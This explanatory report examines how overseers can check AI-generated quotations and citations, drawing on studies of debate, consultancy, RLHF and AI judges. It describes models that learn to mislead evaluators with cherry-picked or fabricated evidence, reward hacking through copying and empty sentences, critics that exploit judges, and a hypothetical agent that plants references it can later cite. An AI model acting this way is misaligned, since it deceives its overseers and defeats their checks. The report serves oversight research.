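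Debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human advisers. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges, fooling them 13% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 40% for human consultants. It also quoted much less than people did and kept repeating itself. The comparison between people and GPT-4 is imperfect because the researchers introduced consultancy and the AI advisers partway through the project and the participants changed over time. Still, it fits the idea that a second adviser matters more when the first is good at misleading the judge.

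Most wrong verdicts in the AI debates had a different cause. The story often contained a passage that proved the right answer or refuted the opponent, but the debater with the right answer didn't quote it. A better debater could prevent many of these mistakes. The 26% in which the right answer was hard to show by quotation are a tougher problem, because there may be no short passage to quote.

### More persuasive advisers

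Khan and colleagues made their advisers more persuasive without training them. The adviser writes several versions of an argument, another model estimates how likely each is to persuade the judge, and only the highest-rated version goes into the transcript. Choosing from 16 versions is called "best-of-16" selection. This method made the AI judge more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies.

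A small calculation explains how this can happen. Let R be how often the judge accepts the consultant's answer when it is right, and W how often the judge accepts it when it is wrong. As each case makes up half of the consultancies,

accuracy = ½ × R + ½ × (1 − W) = ½ + ½ × (R − W).

Accuracy therefore depends only on the difference between R and W. The AI judges' 54% accuracy means they accepted a right answer just 8 percentage points more often than a wrong one. If better persuasion raised R from 80% to 90% and W from 50% to 75% (invented figures), accuracy would fall from 65% to 57.5%. If the consultant always persuades the judge, accuracy is 50%, even if every quotation is genuine.

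In the experiment, selection helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. The researchers tentatively suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending the truth but bad at defending falsehoods, so they had more room to improve at defending falsehoods. In debates, however, the more persuasive models had a larger advantage when they argued for the right answer.

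Taking the majority verdict from several runs of the same AI judge did not improve accuracy in consultancies either. Accuracy rose by 4 points in debates but fell by up to half a point in consultancies. Repeating the judgement can even out random errors, but in a consultancy every run is based on the same one-sided selection of passages.

The benefit for debate may be less general than this experiment suggests. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covered nine tasks with other models. Stronger debaters again led to more accurate verdicts, but the effect was small, and choosing the best of four arguments made no substantial difference. Neither team trained its advisers to win, and such training could change their behaviour far more than choosing among a few drafts does.

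### Finding evidence and checking it

In three of the nine tasks, the judge could not read the source article, but a tool checked the advisers' quotations from it. On these tasks, Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat both consultancy and answering without the article for every AI judge except the weakest. But every judge, including the weakest, did best when it read the article. An overseer who can read the source should do that instead of relying on selected quotations.

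On the other tasks, which covered mathematics, code, logic, general knowledge and images, the judge could see everything the advisers could. Debate still did better than consultancy, but it had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

Consultancy is easy to beat because the researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested *open consultancy*, in which the consultant argues for whichever answer it would choose itself. This is closer to how people use a chatbot. On the tasks with a hidden article, the consultant chose the correct answer 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate overall than in the equivalent form of debate.

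That result is less reassuring than it seems, because a judge who always agreed with the consultant would be right 88% of the time without ever catching a mistake. The actual judges came close to this, finding the consultant about equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. In debate they rejected many more of the wrong choices, though they also rejected more of the right ones. An overseer who wants to catch a capable system's occasional errors may prefer debate even if it lowers overall accuracy.

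In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest that some of debate's success with hidden texts comes from retrieving evidence rather than from checking answers better. The debaters find relevant passages in a text that the judge can't search, and the benefit shrinks once the judge can see the text. This is their reading of earlier studies, which differ in too many ways to settle the question. But it would explain why AI judges did best with quotations alone, why arguments added nothing for the crowd workers, and why so many wrong verdicts in debates resulted from a missing passage.

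Retrieval can't be the whole explanation, since debate sometimes helps when there is nothing to retrieve. In their own experiments, Elasky and colleagues showed the judge a programming problem or a logic puzzle together with a stronger model's answer. Another copy of the stronger model then acted as a critic and said whether it agreed. The task involved no quotations. Compared with hearing only from the model that wrote the answer, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. (The score gives equal weight to how well the judge handles right and wrong answers.)

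In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without testing it. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The first criticism produced nearly all of the gain, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. Because there were only five pairings, the researchers treat their explanation as a hypothesis.

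If they are right, a hidden source limits what even a very good critic can do. A judge can run a program in their head or work through a puzzle, but can't check a statement about a text they haven't seen. The judge can only ask whether the quoted words support the statement, so the critic has to find words that do.

### From one story to a literature

The experiments used short stories, and a story can't be wrong about its own plot. If a reliable narrator says that the captain died, then in the story the captain died. Judges therefore never had to ask whether a plausible passage came from a flawed trial or a withdrawn guideline. The experiments test how well judges cope with missing context and one-sided selection of quotations, but not how well they cope with unreliable sources.

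The advisers also had the whole text. The debaters with the right answer still failed to use important passages, and this will probably happen more often when they have to search thousands of papers. In the previous section's example, a claim starts with an even chance of being true. If an opponent who would find 80% of existing refutations finds none, that chance rises to 78%. If the opponent would find only 20%, it rises to just 55%.

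Michael and colleagues are more hopeful, because their judges reached 84% accuracy after seeing 3.5% of a story, which suggests that judges might not need to read much of a larger body of text either. But 3.5% of a story was only about 970 characters. The same number of characters would be 0.0035% of a thousand articles of that length, and the verdict would depend almost entirely on who picked them. Michael and colleagues also expect that judges will find it harder to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant when the question draws on more material.

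The choice of questions also made the task easier. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered the same way and called unambiguous. The judge also knew that one of two options was right. Questions about a scientific literature often have more than two possible answers, and the studies may disagree. The judge then also needs to know the balance of evidence, which a few quotations from each side can hide.

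One of the hidden-article tasks used by Kenton and colleagues comes a little closer to debates that quote published research, because it uses very difficult science questions instead of questions about fiction. But each question came with an article that explained the answer. Khan and colleagues say it is an open question whether their approach would work for such debates. A direct test could give the advisers several hundred papers, including some with known errors, and ask about a point on which the papers conflict.

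## What happens when a system is trained to produce quotations that pass?

The system may learn to pick quotations that win approval, whether or not its answers are right. The experiments below measured parts of this effect, but none measured how much more selective a model's quotations become when a program rejects the invented ones.

Most chatbots go through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people will prefer. The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the score rises without the answers getting better.

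Suppose a model in training claims that velorin prevents strokes, although most trials found no effect. Its answer could be rated well with either an invented quotation or a genuine one from the single favourable trial. If a quotation check gives every invented quotation a score of zero, training will make inventions rarer, but the genuine quotation will still score well. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

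*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that a model can fake a citation whenever it is asked to support a claim, because it can always write a well-formed reference. For other kinds of reward hacking, researchers can plant a loophole in a task and detect with certainty when a model uses it. Checking a quotation against its source gives similar certainty about whether it was invented, but not about whether it is representative.

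### GopherCite's reward model

Menick and colleagues trained GopherCite's reward model on 33,242 pairs of answers that raters had compared. The reward model received the question, the answer and the chosen quotation, but not the document the quotation came from. The researchers left the document out so that the model's input would match what a human user sees. As a result, the model couldn't mark down a quotation that the next sentence in the document contradicted.

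GopherCite's developers used the reward model both to train GopherCite further and to choose the best of several drafts. Reinforcement learning raised the share of single drafts that raters found supported and plausible from 50.4% to 60.9% on short factual questions, and from 36.4% to 46.3% on questions that needed an explanation. Choosing the best of 64 drafts, without reinforcement learning, raised the shares from the same baselines to 80.0% and 57.9%. The test sets had only 115 and 121 questions, so the ten-point gains are imprecise. They also measure raters' approval, which the reward model had learned to predict.

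Choosing among many drafts also makes it easier to find a quotation for a wrong answer. Suppose each draft has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of pairing a false answer with a genuine quotation that the reward model finds convincing. Among 64 independent drafts, the chance of at least one such pair is

1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 96%.

A true answer with a good quotation could still beat a false one, but sometimes no such quotation exists. The false answer may then be the only one with something to quote, as with the earlier question about Red Bull. Menick and colleagues call their format "adversarial" to questions of this kind. The bias starts before the reward model is involved, because the researchers first trained GopherCite on examples that raters had marked as both plausible and supported. That set excluded true answers that lacked a supporting quotation.

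GopherCite could also decline to answer when the reward model's score was low. When it attempted only 70% of the questions, raters approved more than 90% of its short factual answers and more than 80% of its explanations. Declining helps when the best available quotation is weak, but it may not help with a well-known myth, because the same reward model's score determines whether the quotation is good enough.

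The version of GopherCite that did badly on TruthfulQA answered with whichever of 16 drafts had the highest reward score. Menick and colleagues don't report how truthful it was without this selection, so the result doesn't show that optimising for approval made the answers less true.

### What WebGPT's developers hoped for and feared

A few months before GopherCite, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) described a similar system built at OpenAI. A version of GPT-3 searched the web through a text-only browser and saved passages with a "quote" command, which worked only if the text was on the current page. Raters then compared pairs of answers along with their references.

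The researchers expected the references to make the raters' feedback more accurate, because it is easier to judge whether sources support a claim than whether the claim is true. They also expected raters to agree more often, because it is easier to write an unambiguous procedure for judging support. Users could also follow up on the sources themselves.

"WebGPT: Browser-assisted question-answering with human feedback" warns that training a model on labelers' judgments of its referenced answers "incentivizes models to cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing". The paper says the problem would probably get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions, and suggests debate as a remedy. It reports early signs of the problem, since WebGPT tended to accept the assumptions built into a question. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something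 and make a wish, WebGPT replied that a wish can come true "by the power of thought".

The warning was a forecast, and WebGPT's measured results were fairly good. On TruthfulQA, 75% of its best model's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. It beat GPT-3 on both measures, though the comparison isn't exact because people scored WebGPT's answers and a program scored GPT-3's. Nakano and colleagues partly attribute the results to the search engine's filtering and to their instructions to raters to value trustworthy references. Rewarding good sources as well as support for the claims may therefore have helped.

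The WebGPT paper also raises the possibility that a model able to edit Wikipedia might write a reliable-looking reference and then cite it. Training would reinforce the trick if it worked. The quotation would pass a check because the words would be on the page. WebGPT could only search and follow links, but an agent that can post to websites could do this.

### Raters who approved more wrong answers

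Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training made a model better at convincing people of wrong answers. They trained Llama-2-7B, a small and now old model, to choose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argue for its choice. One version used a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and the other used one trained on the general preferences of chatbot users. Afterwards, 35 evaluators, who could see both the argument and the full passage, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right.

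Training barely changed how often the model was right, but it made wrong answers more convincing. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators' approval of the wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific reward model, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general one. When the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers, it misled evaluators far less often.

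Wen and colleagues read the arguments and the evaluators' comments and found both selected and invented evidence, but they don't report how much of the increase came from each. The model had invented evidence before this training, but evaluators found its later inventions more convincing. In one example of selection, the question was whether the Belphins in a science-fiction story are robots or aliens. They are robots, but the trained model quoted fragments of the story to argue that they are aliens and persuaded the evaluator.

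The researchers don't describe any program that checked the quotations, and in one of their examples they identify statistics inside quotation tags as fabricated. Checking the quotations would have reduced the effect by an unknown amount, so the rise of about 24 points can't be applied to systems that verify quotations.

Researchers also disagree about whether the training was realistic. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models never saw the story. The model in training saw so little of it that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. It could therefore raise its score only by sounding right, which they think is why it faked quotations.

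The researchers repeated the training with the general reward model, gave the full story to both models, and switched to the newer Llama 3.1 with a prompt to reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they withheld the story again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing story therefore can't be the only cause of the original result. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

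*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team, who say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because people short of time can't check a long document either, and that cutting texts short is common in training. The first point is somewhat persuasive for quotation schemes, since GopherCite's reward model also judged quotations without the document. But cutting the text so short that the model can't find the answer is harder to defend, and it probably inflated the effect.

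### Rewards for citations

Developers now also train research agents with rewards for their citations, which an AI judge usually scores. For *DR Tulu* (2025), part of the citation reward is the share of citations that point to a real stored snippet. The judge also scores each cited claim 1 for full support from its snippets, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) weights the content of the citations at 0.6 and their format at 0.4. Neither citation reward tests whether the snippet is true or whether other sources contradict it, although both systems use separate rubrics to reward other qualities.

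The judge's instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* describe full support partly with the words "Statement and snippet parts are almost identical." An easy way to satisfy that description is to copy. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show where such a reward can lead. They rewarded a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, for the share of sentences in its answer that the supplied passages supported. This share is

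R = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a),

where s_a is the share of the model's own sentences that the passages support, s_c is the same share for copied sentences, and ρ is the proportion of sentences that it copies. In one set of answers, human annotators found 12.2% of the models' own sentences unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. At those rates, a model that goes from copying 40% of its sentences to copying all of them raises R from 91.9% to 98.1%, without writing a single more reliable sentence of its own.

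The table shows what happened in training, including two attempts to prevent the copying. "Exact match" measures how many reference answers appear in the model's text.

| Training | Support reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Questions declined | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward only | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
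| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Support rose while correctness fell. Much of the fall is probably due to omission, since a 14-word answer has little room for several reference answers. It doesn't mean that the remaining sentences became false. The penalties mostly led the system to replace copying with other ways to raise the score, such as refusing to answer or writing empty sentences like "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

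Pham and colleagues had more success when they gave credit only for sentences that the model wrote itself rather than copied, that said more than the question did, and that the passages supported. Across four models and five datasets, this typically cut the error rate of such sentences by 38%. Two AI judges still rated the answers as a whole only about as good as those of the models without this training. A system that quotes its sources has to copy the quotations, so a developer would have to exempt them and apply this rule only to the claims beside them.

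Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, report that support and correctness rose together when they tied one reward to the other. They trained search agents on puzzle questions with known answers, each of which breaks down into several facts. A fact counts if the agent names the people or things involved, the cited pages support it, and other supported facts connect it to the final answer. The reward is

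0.7 × C + 0.3 × C × S,

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and S compares the share of facts established with the best attempt at the same question. A wrong answer therefore earns nothing, however good its citations are. The researchers also count at most 20 cited pages, because an agent could otherwise raise its score by citing a great many.

Agents trained this way cited more complete evidence than agents rewarded for correctness alone, and they answered correctly more often in all 16 comparisons, by 1 to 13 percentage points. But this method requires the right answers in advance, which an overseer of a more capable system often doesn't have.

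When the correct answers aren't known, a rising reward is weak evidence that a model is improving. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) says that its training curve shows the model fitting the reward model, and it uses an independent judge for a separate comparison. The reward model gave the correct verdict in about 84% of benchmark cases, which left many errors that training could exploit.

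Researchers could measure selective quotation directly by training two models for approval, one with a quotation check and one without. People with access to all the documents could count how often each model's quotations conflicted with the balance of the evidence. The closest result so far comes from the consultancies described earlier, in which choosing the most persuasive of several drafts made AI judges less accurate.

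### Training with a critic

The GopherCite and WebGPT papers both suggested that an opponent could expose misleading quotations. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of an opponent during training, but on mathematics problems rather than quotations. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both a solver and a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker judge voted eight times on each case. If six votes went to the solver, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

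Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. That may matter more in practice, because developers who don't have the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

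The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for longer critiques. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every case. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain real errors. The researchers think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some similar way. They also cite a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

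The idea that a trained critic would reduce selective quotation is a prediction, not a finding. When the judge can't see the source, the critic would have to quote the missing context, which uses up its word limit. Developers could exempt verified quotations from the limit, but then the critic might win by quoting more. Crowd workers in the first QuALITY study were more likely to choose an answer that came with more passages.

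## Can an AI judge check the steps that string matching leaves out?

An AI judge can check whether a quotation supports a claim, though it makes many mistakes. It needs more than the claim and the quotation to assess context, source reliability or representativeness.

### From a claim and a passage to a verdict

An AI judge takes a claim and a passage and returns a verdict, such as "supported" or "unsupported". The judge can be a general-purpose language model with written instructions or a small model trained for this task. Many judges first estimate the probability that the passage supports the claim, as a score between 0 and 1. A program then flags every citation whose score is at or below a chosen threshold.

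String matching under a stated rule gives the same answer every time, but an AI judge may not. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), a model judged the same 293 requests twice, with settings meant to remove randomness, and changed its verdict on 20. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) ran one open model, gpt-oss-120b, through two hosting services with the same prompt, and the verdicts differed on 22% of 279 claims.

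A judge's errors matter more than its repeatability. A judge can miss an unsupported citation or wrongly flag a good one, and judges differ widely in how they balance the two errors. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* compared five judges on the same AI-written answers about scientific literature. The share of citations that a judge called unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%.

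Much of that gap came from false alarms. On a separate set of claims that people had labelled, the strictest judge rejected three-quarters of the supported ones. The most lenient accepted 90% of the supported claims but also 46% of the unsupported ones. Judges also disagreed about which citations were bad. In comparisons among three of them, one judge accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that another had flagged. A reported rate of unsupported citations therefore means little unless the report names the judge. A judge that agrees well with people on one kind of material, as in the clinical study, may not do so on another.

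### A guarantee and the assumption behind it

The same researchers tried to give an imperfect judge a known catch rate, meaning the share of unsupported citations that it flags. They used a statistical method called *split conformal prediction*. It starts with n citations that are known to be unsupported. The judge scores them, and a program sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To catch a share 1 − α of unsupported citations, the program sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where

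k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 known unsupported citations and a target of 90%, k is 90. If nothing distinguishes a new unsupported citation from these 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The program flags it if it falls in the first 90 places, so the chance of flagging it is 90%. This works even with a poor judge, but the threshold may then be so high that the program also flags many good citations.

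*Exchangeability*, the condition that nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones, did not hold in the researchers' own test. They had set the threshold with 1,375 mismatches, each pairing an answer with an irrelevant passage from the same research paper. These were easy to spot, and the judge gave them an average score of 0.20. The threshold caught 90% of further mismatches of the same kind, as guaranteed.

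The researchers then applied the threshold to 71 harder, human-labelled cases, in which the passage was on the claim's exact topic but contradicted it. The judge gave these an average score of 0.50, and the threshold caught only 37% of them, far below the promised 90%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 48%. The researchers regard these cases as close to the hardest an overseer would meet, and expect the catch rate in ordinary use to fall between 37% and 90%.

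Raising the threshold from 0.42 to 0.83 restored the 90% catch rate on the hard cases. But the program would then flag about 46% of the citations in the AI-written answers for a person to check, compared with 3% to 6% for two research agents at the old threshold.

To reset the threshold for a new system, the researchers recommend labelling at least 200 of its flagged citations. This seems likely to repeat the problem, because the sample would exclude unsupported citations that scored too high to be flagged. A random sample would include them, but if one citation in twenty is unsupported, it would take about 4,000 labels to find 200 unsupported ones. Setting a threshold would be even harder for a system trained to get high scores from the judge, and the researchers leave that case to future work.

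### The right case and the wrong page

A legal database can show that a cited case doesn't exist, but not that a real case fails to support the lawyer's point. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested fourteen model configurations on the second problem, using citations from American court opinions and legal briefs.

Verma treated the original citations as correct and altered copies of them in three ways. The easiest alteration substituted an unrelated case. A harder one substituted another case cited in the same opinion. The hardest kept the right case and changed only the page number. The model read the paragraph that contained the citation, along with the text of the cited page, and decided whether the citation supported the point. (If the citation gave no page, the model received the whole case.)

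The models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases and 74% to 93% of the substitutes from the same opinion. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions, and 52% to 83% in briefs. A wrong page from the right case usually concerns the same dispute and often the same legal doctrine, and the models tended to accept this overlap as support.

In one example, an opinion quotes a securities case as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context". The altered citation leads to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something very similar. It made such claims in about two-thirds of the wrong-page cases it missed, so readers can't rely on an AI judge's written explanation instead of reading the page.

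A string-matching program would have easily caught many of these mistakes. When GPT-5 missed a wrong page and the paragraph contained a quotation, the quoted words were absent from that page 92% of the time. An overseer who adds an AI judge should therefore keep the quotation check.

Verma then gave the models stricter instructions. The models had to reject a citation if quoted words were missing from the page, judge that page and not the case in general, and distinguish a shared topic from support for the specific point. The table shows how the instructions affected results on court opinions for five of the configurations.

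| Model | Wrong pages caught, before | Wrong pages caught, after | Good citations flagged, before | Good citations flagged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 51.5% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% | 66.2% | 11.2% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 68.8% | 11.6% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 73.2% | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 77.9% | 11.9% | 36.4% |

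With the instructions, every configuration caught more wrong pages but also flagged more good citations. Verma concludes that the instructions made the models more sceptical overall, not more selective. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash but seems too harsh for Claude Opus 4.6, whose detection rate for wrong pages rose by 15 percentage points while its false alarm rate rose by one.

Even a low false-alarm rate creates work when most citations are good. Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations in a set of opinions point to the wrong page. With the stricter instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about 26 of them and wrongly flag about 48 good citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash would catch about 39 and wrongly flag about 346.

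Some of the altered citations may still have supported the point by chance. Three legal analysts checked small samples and agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time, so the true catch rates could be somewhat higher. Newer models may also do better, although Claude Opus 4.6 caught fewer wrong pages than two smaller Claude models.

### Judges that see both sides

To check representativeness, a judge must weigh several pieces of evidence together. Xu tested this on 150 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims that people have fact-checked with evidence from the web. Annotators had labelled the evidence on all 150 as conflicting. Each judge received the evidence the annotators had gathered and could answer that it supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient.

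The judges often chose one side when the evidence conflicted, although their instructions prohibited this and included three worked examples. Mistral Small 4 did so on 21.3% of the claims, GPT-5.6 Terra on 29.3%, Claude Sonnet 5 on 30.0% and gpt-oss-120b on 48.0%. When Xu replaced these instructions with a short, neutral description of each answer, the rates rose to between 59% and 64%.

One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. An earlier panel of three models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 96%.

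Xu checked whether the judges had overlooked the conflict by asking them about the same evidence in a fresh session. They had to say whether it contained material on both sides and quote some from each. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had chosen one side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. Where the dataset agreed with their one-sided verdicts, they reported a conflict only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. Xu draws no conclusion about the other two judges, because in the fresh session they often failed to report a conflict even where their own verdict had been "conflicting".

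At least for those two judges, an overseer can learn more by asking for the evidence on each side than by asking only for a verdict. Having the judge list the evidence before deciding is a less reliable fix. It reduced one-sided verdicts for three of the four judges, but most of those verdicts remained. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 17 fewer one-sided verdicts on the conflicting claims, but it wrongly answered "conflicting" on 11 more claims whose evidence pointed one way.

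Nobody has independently validated the labels behind these rates. Xu planned a review, but in a trial round two reviewers agreed on only 10 of 20 claims, and the main review didn't go ahead. The 21% to 48% rates therefore measure disagreement with the dataset's labels, and some of the one-sided verdicts may be right. The finding about recognition is slightly better supported, because in all 57 cases the judge itself supplied quotations from both sides.

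### Rules for accepting a verdict

Developers can also have a program reject a verdict when the rest of the judge's reply doesn't back it up. Pavlíček and colleagues tested four such rules on their 293 claims, 100 of which came from AVeriTeC. The judge was a small open model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters. Besides its verdict, it reported which way each passage pointed, how confident it was, and how much of the claim the evidence covered. The rules were:

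- a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the judge marked as pointing that way with a confidence of 0.6 or more;
- a "supported" verdict needs evidence that, according to the judge, covers the claim;
- the judge must answer "conflicting" if it marked passages on both sides, and only then;
- if the claim contains a phrase such as "said" or "according to", a second call to the model must confirm who made the statement and when.

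When a verdict broke a rule, the program replaced it with "not enough information", which happened 24 times. Ten of the replaced verdicts had been right, five had been wrong and became right, and nine were wrong both before and after. The number of correct verdicts fell from 220 to 215 overall, and from 71 to 65 on the AVeriTeC claims.

The fourth rule caused most of the mistaken rejections. It blocked ten verdicts, seven of which were right. In one case, the claim was that 35% of Nigeria's revenue "goes to states", and the program treated "states" as a reporting verb. The five verdicts that the third rule blocked were all wrong.

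An abstention can mislead an overseer about what is missing, even though these rules treat it as the safe choice. The system answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the dataset labelled as supported or refuted. In 33 of these, the judge had all the evidence the annotators had relied on. The rules caused 18 of the 33 abstentions, and the judge caused the other 15. In five of the 18, the judge concluded "refuted" in its reasoning but entered "supported" as its verdict, and the rules could detect the contradiction but not correct it.

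The developers had used these same claims while working on the system, so the figures may not hold for new claims. The rules' effect on the number of correct verdicts also varies by judge. In a separate test of ten judges, which left out the fourth rule, it ranged from a gain of four to a loss of fifteen.

The judge made the opposite mistake when it had more text to search. For 65 claims based on Wikipedia, the dataset's correct answer was "not enough information". The judge gave that answer for 49 of them when it could search only a few dozen selected passages, which often included nothing on the subject. When it could search all of Wikipedia, it gave that answer for only 14, and nearly all of its errors were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". As with the legal citations, the judge seems to have based verdicts on text that was on the right topic but didn't justify them. A few of these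 verdicts may be correct, since Wikipedia could contain evidence that the annotators missed.

### What the judge has in front of it

A more accurate judge would make fewer of these mistakes, but it still couldn't assess information it never received. If it receives only the claim and the quotation about velorin, it can't determine whether the quoted sentence describes a hypothetical result, comes from a trial with swapped labels, or contradicts five other trials, because its input is the same in all three cases.

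| What the judge receives | What it can assess | What it cannot assess |
|---|---|---|
| The claim and the quotation | Whether the quoted words support the claim | Context, source reliability, representativeness |
| The whole document as well | Context, and any errors the document itself reveals | Other errors in the source, representativeness |
| Several sources that someone else chose | Whether those sources agree | Whether they fairly represent the rest |

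In the first row, a judge can notice the kinds of overstatement found in the clinical study. It can also notice clues to the context in the quotation itself, such as the word "slogan" in the sentence about Red Bull. But whether a quotation supports a claim sometimes depends on the rest of the document. For example, a judge would need the trial report to tell whether the velorin patients had high blood pressure.

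The third row applies to Xu's test, in which annotators had already gathered evidence from both sides. When a judge can search for evidence itself, its verdict depends on how well it searches rather than on someone else's selection.

Giving a judge the document also doesn't ensure that it uses the context. The judge behind the 90% guarantee reads a long passage in overlapping windows of 600 characters, and the program counts the passage as supporting the claim if any window does. If a trial report states a result in one paragraph and withdraws it two paragraphs later, the window containing the result can still get a high score, and the withdrawal can't lower it.

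## Which assurances does a quotation check give an overseer, and which arguments claim more?

A quotation check that works properly guarantees that a given string of characters occurs in a given stored document, under a given matching rule. An overseer can rely on that completely, but any share of the claims that cite the quotations could still be false.

### What follows from a match

A quotation check with a strict matching rule catches invented wording. If the program records where it found the string, the overseer knows where to start reading. An auditor can also check a sample of claims faster, because they don't have to search the document for the relevant passage.

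A system could pass a quotation check every time by copying the first sentence of a document beside every claim. Menick and colleagues created baselines for GopherCite in a similar way. They paired correct answers to questions that people had typed into Google with genuine text from the Wikipedia article that contained the answer. Raters then judged whether each answer was supported and plausible.

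| Text shown beside the correct answer | Rated supported and plausible |
|---|---|
| A random sentence from the article | 3.5% |
| The article's first sentence | 19.1% |
| The sentence closest in wording to the question and answer | 51.3% |
| A passage chosen by a human annotator | 83.5% |

The answers were the same in every row, and all the text was genuine, so a quotation check would have given all four methods a perfect score. The top row also shows that a claim can be true even when its quotation is useless.

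### What an audit adds

An overseer can set a limit on failures by checking a random sample. Suppose they draw 300 claims at random from all those with verified quotations, open the documents, and find that every quotation supports its claim. If 1% of all the claims lacked support, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

If the failure rate were 1%, a random sample of 300 claims would contain no failures just under 5% of the time, and a higher rate would make a clean sample even less likely. An overseer who finds no failures in such a sample can therefore put the failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. In general, a clean sample of n claims gives a limit of about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 claims. A single failure among the 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

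The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is. If the true failure rate is 1% or more, the audit will wrongly pass less than 5% of the time. An overseer who discards a sample with a failure in it and draws another loses this protection, because repeated draws will eventually produce a clean sample.

The limit applies only to claims of the same kind. A clean audit of answers about clinical guidelines doesn't cover answers drawn from the open web or answers from the next version of the model. The limit also holds only if the auditor makes no mistakes. If the auditor notices only half of the failures, it doubles to about 2%. An audit of support alone would miss the velorin report with the swapped labels. For the limit to cover all of these faults together, the auditor also has to check context and source reliability for the same 300 claims.

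Current systems would probably not produce a sample with no unsupported claims. In the clinical study, even the most successful model went beyond the quotation in 21% of the claims that had a verified quotation. At that rate, the chance that the first ten claims are all supported is about 9%. The audit is still worth doing, because from 63 failures in 300 the overseer could infer that the true rate is probably between 16% and 26%.

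Quotations make such audits practical. If checking a claim took two minutes with a quotation and fifteen without one (invented figures), checking 300 claims would take 10 hours instead of 75.

### The case for claim-level auditability

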